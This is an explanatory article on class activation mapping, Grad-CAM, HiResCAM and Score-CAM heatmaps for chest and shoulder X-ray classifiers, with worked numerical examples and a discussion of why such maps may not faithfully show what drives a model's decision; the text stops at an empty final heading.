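# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM for chest and shoulder X-ray classifiers, and what their heatmaps show about model reasoning

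## What does an X-ray classifier compute, and what is a heatmap said to show?

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a technique for explaining the output of a neural network that classifies images. It produces a heatmap, or saliency map, which is a colored overlay showing each region's supposed importance to the output. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM are later variants that calculate the overlay differently. All three are common in radiology, where researchers train networks to detect fractures, pneumonia or a collapsed lung on X-ray images (radiographs) and print heatmaps beside the results, often as evidence that the network relies on the right anatomy. Whether the heatmaps support that conclusion depends partly on what the network computes.

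### From radiograph to decision

In *MURA*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to classify radiographs of the shoulder, arm and hand as normal or abnormal. Their program scales each image to 320 × 320 pixels and passes it to a 169-layer DenseNet, a type of convolutional neural network.

A convolutional layer has many small filters, each a grid of numbers called weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and simple textures. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input, so their filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between convolutions, the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function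 that sets negative values to zero and leaves other values unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the maps by replacing each small block of cells with its average or maximum.

A DenseNet halves the image's height and width five times, so the 320 × 320 image becomes a stack of 10 × 10 feature maps. Any heatmap built from this final stack is coarse, because each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Each cell's value also depends on pixels well outside its square.

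Global average pooling then replaces each of the last feature maps by its mean value, and a linear layer combines the means into a class score, or logit:

*s* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *b*

Here *m*₁ is the mean of the first feature map, *w*₁ is its weight, and *b* is a constant. (CAM uses the same weights to add up the feature maps themselves instead of their means.) The score can be any number, and the sigmoid function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns it into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. A patient's study often contains several views, so the MURA program averages their probabilities and calls the study abnormal if the average exceeds 0.5. The distance between a class score and the threshold, called the decision margin, is a rough measure of confidence.

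Training sets the weights using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training software computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every weight, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Grad-CAM uses a different gradient, that of the class score with respect to the feature maps. In MURA, the only training signal is the label "normal" or "abnormal", which does not indicate where the abnormality is. If a cue in the corner of the film predicts the label as well as a fracture does, using it reduces the error just as much.

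A vision transformer, the main alternative design, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the others, so distant parts of the image interact from the first layer on. The transformer produces no convolutional feature maps. Convolutional networks remain competitive, however. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) benchmarked models on 816,183 chest radiographs and found that ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, outperformed the transformer ViT-B/16 on images of adults.

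### How researchers score a classifier

Sensitivity is the share of images with a finding in which the classifier calls the finding present. Specificity is the share of images without the finding in which it calls the finding absent. Both change with the threshold, unlike the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A classifier that is right on 77.6% of a balanced image set, where chance agreement is 50%, has a kappa of 0.552.

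The network that Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on MURA flagged 81.5% of abnormal studies and left 88.7% of normal ones unflagged, with an AUROC of 0.929. On shoulder studies, its kappa was 0.729, compared with 0.791 to 0.864 for three radiologists.

A classifier can have a good AUROC and still make bad decisions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet on images from one American hospital and ran it on images from another. For edema (fluid in the lungs), its AUROC stayed above 0.82, so it still ranked the images fairly well. But its sensitivity at the old threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which means it missed nearly every case.

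### The image collections

Much of the research on X-ray heatmaps draws on a few public collections. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) published chest images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health in *ChestX-ray8*, then enlarged the set into ChestX-ray14. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) provided images from Stanford Hospital, and *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) provided images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Shoulder collections include a subset of MURA, which *Trustworthy deep learning framework for the detection of abnormalities* (Alzubaidi, Salhi and colleagues, 2024) used, and a small set of implant images, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Shoulder Implant X-Ray Manufacturer Classification* (2020). The last column of the table lists reference regions, the boxes or outlines that a radiologist or surgeon drew around a finding.

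| Collection | Images | Labels | Source of the labels | Reference regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 14 findings | Text mining of radiology reports | Boxes on 983 images |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 14 observations | Rules applied to reports; radiologists for the validation and test sets | Outlines on a subset, from a later project |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | 22 local findings, 6 image-level labels | 17 radiologists: three per training image, a consensus of five per test image | Boxes around the local findings |
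| MURA, shoulder subset | 8,942 | Normal or abnormal | Radiologists, during routine reading | None |
| Shoulder implants | 597 | Depuy (294), Zimmer (149), Cofield (83), Tornier (71) | Manufacturer's name in the file name | None |

These labels are less reliable than they look in the table. A label mined from a report records what a radiologist wrote, and radiologists leave out findings that are already known. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) describes a radiologist's review of about 700 images each from ChestX-ray14 and MURA. Only 60% of the images labeled pneumonia were consistent with pneumonia, even under a generous rule. Among the images labeled pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), 80% showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and often no other sign of it. The MURA shoulder labels matched the review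 on 82% of the studies the radiologist judged abnormal, but on only 64% of those judged normal. The review is one reader's opinion against another's, but the disagreement limits what a "correct" prediction on these datasets can mean.

The label "abnormal" in MURA also covers a wide range of findings. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked the reports of 100 abnormal studies, 53 mentioned fractures, 48 metal hardware, 35 degenerative joint disease and 29 other abnormalities. A network can therefore score well partly by detecting screws and plates.

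The official MURA test set is private, so *Automating Abnormality Detection in Musculoskeletal Radiographs through Deep Learning* (2020) reports results on the public validation set. Alzubaidi and colleagues' 563 shoulder test images appear to come from that set too, since their counts for all seven body parts total 3,196 images and the validation set has 3,197. If so, their results and those of MURA's three radiologists are for different images.

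### Four claims in one argument

Papers that show a heatmap usually argue that the model recognized the lesion, since the map covers it. Under a picture of an elbow with a fracture fixed with screws, Rajpurkar and colleagues print the caption "The model identifies the abnormality as demonstrated by the CAM." Irvin and colleagues show a Grad-CAM map of a patient with edema and write that the model "correctly localizes" the edema. Wang and colleagues write that a peak in the heatmap generally corresponds to disease. Alzubaidi and colleagues treat a map inside the region that an expert circled as a reason for trust, and they distrust a correct, high-confidence prediction because its map fell outside the circle.

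This argument contains at least four claims. The first, localization, is that the heatmap coincides with the reference region. A common check is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest pixel lies inside the region. The second, plausibility, is that the heatmap marks what a human expert expects it to mark. The third, faithfulness, is that the heatmap reflects what changes the model's output. The fourth is that the model's decision is correct.

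Localization and plausibility are closely related. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, gives the example of a pneumonia heatmap that highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of disease, and proposes overlap with a reference region as one measure of plausibility. It adds that people also consider surrounding anatomy when they make decisions, so an expert may accept a heatmap that misses the reference region.

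Faithfulness, unlike plausibility, concerns the model rather than the viewer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the interpretation is faithful." *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language software, warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. An explanation that looks absurd at least makes readers cautious.

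An invented radiograph shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A patient has fallen, and a thin fracture runs through the neck of the humerus, just below the ball of the shoulder joint. A surgeon draws a narrow box around the fracture line. The corner of the film shows a metal letter that the emergency department uses to mark the side of the body. The classifier labels the image abnormal if the class score exceeds 0. To learn what the score depends on, someone covers parts of the image and runs the classifier again.

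| The heatmap marks | Class score | Localization | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fracture line | 2.0; still 1.9 with the fracture covered, but −0.5 with the letter covered | Holds | Holds | Fails | Correct |
| The metal letter | 2.0; still 1.9 with the fracture covered, but −0.5 with the letter covered | Fails | Fails | Holds | Correct |
| The ball of the joint, which the fracture has tilted | 2.0; still 1.8 with the fracture line covered, but −0.3 with the ball covered | Fails | Holds | Holds | Correct |
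| The fracture line | −0.4; −1.5 with the fracture covered | Holds | Holds | Holds | Wrong ("normal") |

The top two rows describe the same network and the same image under two heatmap methods. Most surgeons would prefer the map on the fracture, but only the map on the letter shows what the decision depends on. In the bottom row the network responds to the fracture, but too weakly to cross the threshold, and the printed map could look exactly like the one in the top row. A map can also localize the fracture without being plausible. If its brightest cell falls in the box but most of its color lies over the ribs, it scores a hit in the pointing game even though readers would not find it convincing.

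Real networks show similar gaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to tell three types of brain tumor apart on MRI slices, with and without an extra training term that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The extra term raised the pointing-game hit rate from 27% to 36%, but three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The score for restoring pixels in order of heat improved (0.73 to 0.78), the score for deleting them got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better), and the score for removing whole regions stayed at 0.57. The changes in these scores are about the size of the variation between test folds, and the experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the results support concluding only that faithfulness did not clearly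 improve, not that it fell. Without the extra term, the network classified about 95% of pituitary tumors correctly, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the tumor only 7% of the time.

Conversely, a heatmap may overlap a lesion well even though the model did not use the lesion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists image structure, preprocessing and the network's built-in tendencies as possible reasons.

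### Other ways to make a heatmap

Studies often compare Grad-CAM with methods that alter the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the model and scores the patch by the change in output. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, that approximates the classifier's output near that image. SHAP assigns each region its average contribution to the output over many combinations of the other regions, a rule from cooperative game theory.

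Occlusion can also test other heatmaps, as in the invented example. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied it to medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and ran the model 256 times per image. It used two other tests to check whether each heatmap overlapped the annotated box more than it overlapped shifted and random boxes, and how well it matched radiologists' outlines. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests. The chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed all three, so localization and faithfulness can occur together in a classifier of this kind.

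## How do class activation mapping and Grad-CAM produce a heatmap?

Occlusion reruns the network for every patch it covers, but class activation mapping needs only one run because it reuses numbers the network computes on the way to the class score.

### CAM: the class score laid out on a grid

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Suppose the last feature maps have *H* rows and *W* columns, and let *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) be the activation of feature map *k* in row *u* and column *v*. In this notation, the class score is

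*s* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

The order of addition makes no difference to the result, so the weighted feature maps can be added together first, one cell at a time:

*M*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

*M* is the class activation map. Averaging its cells and adding the bias gives back the score, which means that

Σᵤᵥ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW*(*s* − *b*)

Zhou and colleagues summed each feature map instead of averaging it and set the bias to zero, so the cells of their heatmap add up to the class score.

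Because of this identity, the map rearranges evidence that the score already summarizes and does not measure it independently, as Chapagai and colleagues point out. If a network wrongly gives pneumonia a high score, the map must still contain large positive values somewhere. Strong heat therefore cannot confirm the score, and the only new information in the map is where the heat lies.

A network with two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid can be worked through by hand. The first map has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of −0.5, so the pattern the second map detects counts against the finding. The bias is 0.1.

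| Cell | *A*₁ | *A*₂ | CAM | CAM after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.85. The CAM cells add up to 3, which equals 4 × (0.85 − 0.1). The top left cell raised the score and the bottom right cell lowered it.

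The last column applies ReLU, as most software does before drawing the heatmap. This removes the evidence against the finding. The remaining cells add up to 4, which would correspond to a score of 1.1.

If the activation in the bottom right cell were 10 instead of 2, the score would be −0.15, and a classifier with its threshold at 0 would call the finding absent. The CAM would then hold 4 in the top left and −5 in the bottom right, but after ReLU it would be identical to the map in the table. A reader who sees only the heatmap therefore can't tell whether the classifier called the finding present or absent.

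### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

CAM only works for one type of network, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers in several well-known networks with global average pooling and retrain them. This raised the classification error on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients. Their method has four steps:

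1. Run the image through the network, keeping the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer and the class score before it becomes a probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in those feature maps.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: *L*(*u*, *v*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).

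Score-CAM, a later variant, keeps step 4 but takes its weights from masked copies of the image.

For the networks that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM gives the same map. In the formula for the score, each activation *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) appears exactly once, multiplied by *w*ₖ/*HW*. That number is therefore its gradient, and it is the same in every cell of the feature map. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so αₖ = *w*ₖ/*HW*, and

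*L*(*u*, *v*) = ReLU(Σₖ (*w*ₖ/*HW*) *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)) = (1/*HW*) × ReLU(*M*(*u*, *v*))

Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, but with negative values set to zero and the rest divided by the number of cells. The division doesn't affect the displayed heatmap because the software rescales the map. In the example above, the gradients are 0.25 throughout the first feature map and −0.125 throughout the second, so Grad-CAM gives 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere.

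Chapagai and colleagues checked the equivalence numerically on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by *HW*, the two maps differed by at most 0.0000153, while the peak value was 31.25.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with this ending. CAM and Grad-CAM would have produced visibly identical heatmaps for the DenseNet that Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on MURA, apart from the effect of the ReLU. Agreement between the two maps for such a network is therefore not confirmation, because both methods compute essentially the same map.

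### Which score, and what the ReLU hides

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class score. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Their tests on ImageNet supported this, since removing the ReLU raised the share of images on which the method failed to localize the object from 59.65% to 74.98%.

That reasoning suits photographs that contain several objects. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, hiding the evidence against "cat" mostly hides the dog. But a radiograph classifier often has only two answers, so the evidence against "fracture" is the evidence for "no fracture". Selvaraju and colleagues suggest recovering it by reversing the sign of the gradients before step 3. In the 2 × 2 example, this second map would mark only the bottom right cell. Printing both maps would show a reader the evidence for and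 against "fracture".

Mills, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning applied to standard radiographs improves detection of implant loosening*, trained a network with a single output to separate loose knee implants from fixed ones, and printed heatmaps for one case of each. They warn that the coloring can sometimes appear inverted, because the final layer can produce both positive and negative activations. When the single output rises with looseness, ordinary Grad-CAM marks the evidence for loosening even if the network classifies the implant as fixed. A reader could easily mistake the red area in that heatmap for the evidence that the implant is fixed.

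Heatmaps can also mislead when a network has two outputs. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning Applications in Calcaneal Fracture Diagnosis*, trained five networks to detect heel bone fractures, with one score for "fracture" and one for "no fracture". They computed their heatmaps from the fracture score alone, as is standard, but the predicted probability depends on the difference between the two scores. If a region adds 2 to the fracture score and 3 to the other, it lowers the predicted probability of a fracture, yet the heatmap marks it as evidence for one. Mapping the difference between the scores would avoid this. Chest X-ray classifiers that give each finding its own sigmoid do not have this problem, because each probability depends on one score.

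### When the network ends differently

The proof that CAM and Grad-CAM are equivalent assumes that every cell of a feature map has the same gradient. Whether this is true depends on the head, meaning the layers between the last feature maps and the score.

Some heads keep the gradients equal within each feature map but break the sum identity. Mills and colleagues' network averages each feature map, as CAM requires, but then passes the means through a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each cell still affects the score only through its map's mean, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. But the gradients now vary from image to image, because different hidden neurons are active. Before Grad-CAM's ReLU, the heatmap values add up to the score minus an amount that also varies from image to image. The heatmap therefore shows how the score would respond to small changes to this image, and no longer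 divides up the whole score.

Other heads treat the cells of a feature map differently, and then averaging can put heat in the wrong place. Consider a network that skips the pooling and gives each cell its own weight. With one feature map and a linear layer, the gradients are simply those weights:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
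| Top right | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (3 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5 and colors both top cells equally, as if each supplied half of the evidence for the class. But the top right cell lowered the score. With a bias of zero, the score is 6 − 2 = 4, and setting the top right activation to zero would raise it to 6.

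The opposite error can also occur. If the two gradients were 1 and −1, they would average to zero and the map would be blank, whatever the activations were.

This is Draelos and Carin's objection to Grad-CAM. A single weight can stretch a feature map or flip its sign as a whole, but it cannot change one cell relative to another. Their remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging in step 3. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the products over the feature maps:

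*L*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) × *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

If a network ends in one fully connected layer and HiResCAM is applied to the last convolutional layer, the score is the sum of these products plus a bias. After the ReLU, HiResCAM therefore marks exactly the cells that raised the score. If the network uses global average pooling before the fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM.

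Draelos and Carin do not prove the guarantee for heads with several fully connected layers, and in 2020 they knew of no gradient-based method with this guarantee for every network. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network for which it holds.

The guarantee also concerns cells of the last feature maps, not the pixels behind them.

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on photographs, using versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling so that the maps could differ. They measured how far each map lay from the cells the network had used. HiResCAM scored a distance of 0 for every class, which follows from the proof, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.63 and 3.03. They also had 42 online workers compare 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced which. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps larger, smoother and more focused on the object, even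 though those maps reflected the network's calculation less well. For sofas, for example, 80% of the answers called Grad-CAM more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM.

The disagreement also occurs in medical images. On chest CT scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs for two lung findings, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and chest wall for the same network and scan. Someone who saw only Grad-CAM would have concluded that the network relied on the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

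### Heat where the network cannot look

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network for which they knew part of the correct heatmap in advance. They took a VGG-style network with a final grid of 14 × 14 cells and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. A strip at the bottom of the image, 54 pixels high and covering 24% of the area, therefore could not affect the output. The network still learned to classify photographs, with the right label among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time.

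They tested it on images with one object in the visible part and another object of the same class in the blocked strip. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted large parts of the strip because they give each feature map a single weight. A feature map that responds to dogs gets a positive weight because of the dog at the top, and the same weight then highlights the dog at the bottom. Of the methods that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, only HiResCAM does not use a single weight for the whole map.

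They also proved a version of the result for a simple network with random, untrained weights, one convolutional layer and no access to the lower half of its feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected heat in a blocked cell is above zero wherever the image is not black, and the lower bound on that heat grows with the brightness of the patch. Bone, metal and marker letters are bright on a radiograph, so the result may be relevant to X-ray heatmaps, but the theorem does not cover trained networks.

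A standard DenseNet cannot fail in this way because it weights every cell of the final grid equally when it takes the mean, so all of them can affect the score.

Many published X-ray classifiers have other heads, however. Two of the convolutional networks in the heel-fracture study by Wang and colleagues pass both the maximum and the mean of each feature map to two further linear layers. The gradient of the maximum falls entirely on the highest cell, but Grad-CAM averages it over all 25 cells of the 5 × 5 grid. If the two highest activations are 10 and 9, both cells get almost the same heat from this path, even though only the 10 determines the maximum. Readers can't judge whether this matters if a paper reports "Grad-CAM on InceptionV3" without describing the head.

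### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the heatmap depends on which one is used. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the last one should offer the best compromise, because later layers respond to whole objects and their parts, but fully connected layers discard information about position. When they mapped a cat using successively earlier layers, the heatmaps marked it less and less well.

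An earlier layer produces a sharper heatmap because its grid is finer, but readers may mistake that sharpness for a more precise explanation. The layer's filters respond to simpler patterns, and the network performs many more steps between that layer and the score. Neither the equivalence with CAM nor HiResCAM's guarantee applies at an earlier layer.

Even "the last convolutional layer" can be ambiguous. For their ResNet50, Wang and colleagues used the output of the final convolution in the last block. The network then normalizes these values, adds the block's input and applies a ReLU before passing the result to the head. The proof above covers only the feature maps that the head pools, so it would not apply to a heatmap computed from this earlier output even if the head were plain. Wang and colleagues name the layer they used for each network, so others can repeat the calculation.

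### From a coarse grid to a smooth picture

If each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, a 224 × 224 image is reduced to a 7 × 7 grid, so the heatmap has 49 values for 50,176 pixels. If the radiograph covers 28 centimeters of the shoulder from side to side, each cell covers 4 by 4 centimeters, while a fracture line may be a millimeter wide. Heat on a cell can mean that the network responded to the line, the shape of the surrounding bone or a nearby screw, and the map doesn't show which.

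The size of the grid affects how well the maps locate objects. GoogLeNet normally ends in a 7 × 7 grid, and Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later layers to get 14 × 14. The network then failed to localize the right object in its top five predictions on 43.0% of photographs, down from 49.3%, although its classifications became slightly worse. A 14 × 14 grid can still be too coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture in which the method missed some bicycles, and suggest that the frames were too thin for the grid.

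Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network also shows that a cell can depend on pixels far outside its own square. Only the top five rows of its grid remained connected to the output, and they correspond to the top 80 pixel rows of a 224-pixel image. But the strip with no influence on the output began only at pixel row 170, so a cell in the fifth row depends on pixels up to 90 rows below its square. In a chest image, a warm cell over the lower lung could therefore be responding partly to something below the diaphragm.

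The software enlarges the grid to overlay it on the radiograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centers with gradually changing values. This step produces the smooth contours in published heatmaps. When an orange patch seems to follow the curve of the humeral head, the curve comes mostly from interpolation between a few cells.

Bilinear interpolation also restricts where the peak can be. Away from the image border, the brightest point of the enlarged map always falls at the center of a cell. If a reference box is narrower than a cell and lies between the centers, no heatmap from that grid can count as a hit in the pointing game.

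Some papers print sharper maps, with visible edges and textures. These are often made with Guided Grad-CAM, in which Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to individual pixels. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. Draelos and Carin cite earlier work that found this method partly reconstructs the input image, so a crisp bone edge may reflect the radiograph more than the classifier's decision.

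### Scaling, thresholds and color

Before coloring the heatmap, the software usually rescales each map separately so that its values run from 0 to 1, and the hottest cell is always red. In the first 2 × 2 example, replacing the activation of 4 with 0.04 would lower the score from 0.85 to −0.14, but the rescaled heatmap would look the same. Red marks the highest values in a map, which are not necessarily strong evidence for the finding. Comparing the redness of two patients' heatmaps, or of two findings in one patient, is therefore meaningless unless the maps share a scale.

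Blue is also ambiguous. The ReLU sets negative values to 0, so a cell with strong evidence against the finding gets the same color as a cell with no influence.

Turning a heatmap into a box also requires choosing a threshold. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%. Suppose one cell, 32 pixels wide, has a positive value and its neighbors are zero. After bilinear enlargement, the area above 50% of the maximum is 32 pixels wide at its widest, and the area above 20% is about 51 pixels wide. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% therefore widens the box by more than half without any change in the network, and this can determine whether the box overlaps a lesion.

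In *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, Shahi and Bagale (2025) trained seven networks to detect pneumonia and measured what share of the heat fell inside a rough, fixed outline of the lungs. Before measuring, they kept only the top 20% of values in each map, to suppress what they considered background noise. They conclude that the heatmaps confirm a focus on clinically relevant lung regions, but their printed examples support this conclusion better than their measurements do. For bacterial pneumonia, five of the seven networks had less than half of their remaining heat inside the outline. ResNet-18, one of the two most accurate networks, had only 24% inside, compared with 55% on normal images.

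### Grad-CAM on transformers

On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the convolutional feature maps. The transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. Many transformers also add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the head computes the scores from it.

The usual adaptation of Grad-CAM to transformers treats the first number in every patch's token as one feature map, the second number as another, and so on. Chapagai and colleagues used a transformer that divides a 320 × 320 image into a 20 × 20 grid of patches, which gives 400 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, plus a class token. They dropped the class token, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each number in the patch tokens, and summed the gradients across patches to get one weight for each of the 768 feature maps. For each patch, they multiplied the 768 numbers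 by their weights and added the products. They set negative sums to zero and arranged the 400 results in a 20 × 20 grid.

The grid puts each value back at its patch's original position, but the attention layers have already mixed information between patches, so a token can carry information from the opposite side of the image. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, stress that the rearrangement is only for display and does not mean that the transformer represents space as a grid. The transformer's 20 × 20 grid looks more precise than a 7 × 7 one, but its cells correspond less closely to places in the image.

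Wall and colleagues describe six points within a transformer block from which researchers could take the numbers. One is the tokens just before the attention layer. Another is the table of attention weights, which records how strongly each token draws on every other. The remaining four come later in the block, after attention has mixed the patches. Each choice gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. X-ray studies have made different choices:

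| Study | Network | Where the numbers come from | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Tokens entering the last attention layer | 20 × 20 |
| Shahi and Bagale | ViT-B/16 | Output of the last block's final linear layer | 14 × 14 |
| Wang and colleagues (heel fractures) | XCiT | First normalization in a late block, before the network adds the class token | 14 × 14 |
| Wang and colleagues (heel fractures) | PiT | First normalization in a late block, without the class token | 7 × 7 |

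The choice between the first two rows can determine whether the heatmap shows anything. If the head uses only the class token, the patch tokens can't affect the score after the last attention layer, so their gradients there are exactly zero and the heatmap is zero everywhere. A map from the position in the second row can contain heat only if the head also uses the patch tokens, for instance by averaging them. Taking the tokens before the last attention layer avoids the problem, although Chapagai and colleagues still found that Grad-CAM explained their transformer poorly.

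Few papers discuss such choices. Wall and colleagues searched more than 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method. Two papers can both report "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" even though their calculations differ, so if their heatmaps disagree, a reader cannot tell whether the cause is the network or the way Grad-CAM was adapted.

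## How does Score-CAM differ, and what is "Score-Grad-CAM"?

Score-CAM also adds up weighted feature maps, but it doesn't use gradients to find the weights. Instead, for each feature map, it runs the network on a masked copy of the image and records the class score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Score-CAM* to combine CAM with methods like occlusion.

### The procedure

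1. Run the image *X* through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge one feature map, *A*ₖ, to the size of the image.
3. Rescale it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This gives a mask, *H*ₖ.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. Pixels under the feature map's peak stay as they were, and the others fade.
5. Run the masked image through the network and subtract the class score of a baseline image *X*₀, such as a black one: *C*ₖ = *s*(*X* × *H*ₖ) − *s*(*X*₀).
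6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every feature map, then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: *L*(*u*, *v*) = ReLU(Σₖ *C*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).

The algorithm printed in Wang and colleagues' paper also replaces each *C*ₖ with a softmax weight, e^(*C*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*C*ⱼ), before adding up the maps, so that all the weights are positive and sum to 1.

The earlier 2 × 2 example shows why this step matters. The first feature map (weight 1) has an activation of 4 in the top left cell, and the second (weight −0.5) has an activation of 2 in the bottom right. The bias is 0.1. Suppose each cell responds only to its own quarter of the image and a black quarter produces no activation. The black baseline then scores 0.1.

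| | First feature map | Second feature map |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the image that the mask keeps | Top left | Bottom right |
| Score of the masked image | 1.1 | −0.15 |
| Change from the baseline, *C*ₖ | 1 | −0.25 |
| Heat in that cell, using *C*ₖ | 4 | 0 (−0.5 before the ReLU) |
| Softmax weight | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Heat in that cell, using the softmax weight | 3.1 | 0.45 |

With *C*ₖ as the weight, the heatmap looks the same as Grad-CAM's. With softmax weights, the bottom right cell has 14% of the peak heat, so it looks like weak evidence for the finding even though it lowered the score. Raising the cell's activation from 2 to 10 pushes the network's score below zero, yet the cell's heat rises to 26% of the peak. Softmax weights are never negative, so if the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, the final ReLU has no negative values to remove.

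The choice of baseline also doesn't affect the softmax weights, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves them unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that relative scores are more reliable than raw ones. In their example photograph of a dog and a cat, raw scores produced a "cat" map that covered both animals, while softmax values separated them. The name "Score-CAM" alone doesn't identify which weights a paper used.

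Even without the softmax, Score-CAM does not reduce to CAM on a network with global average pooling. If both final-layer weights in the example were 1, CAM would give the two cells 4 and 2, in proportion to what they add to the score, while Score-CAM would give them 4 and 1. Score-CAM counts each activation twice, once in the score of the masked image and again when it adds up the maps, so it exaggerates the contribution of strong activations relative to weaker ones.

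### The case against gradients

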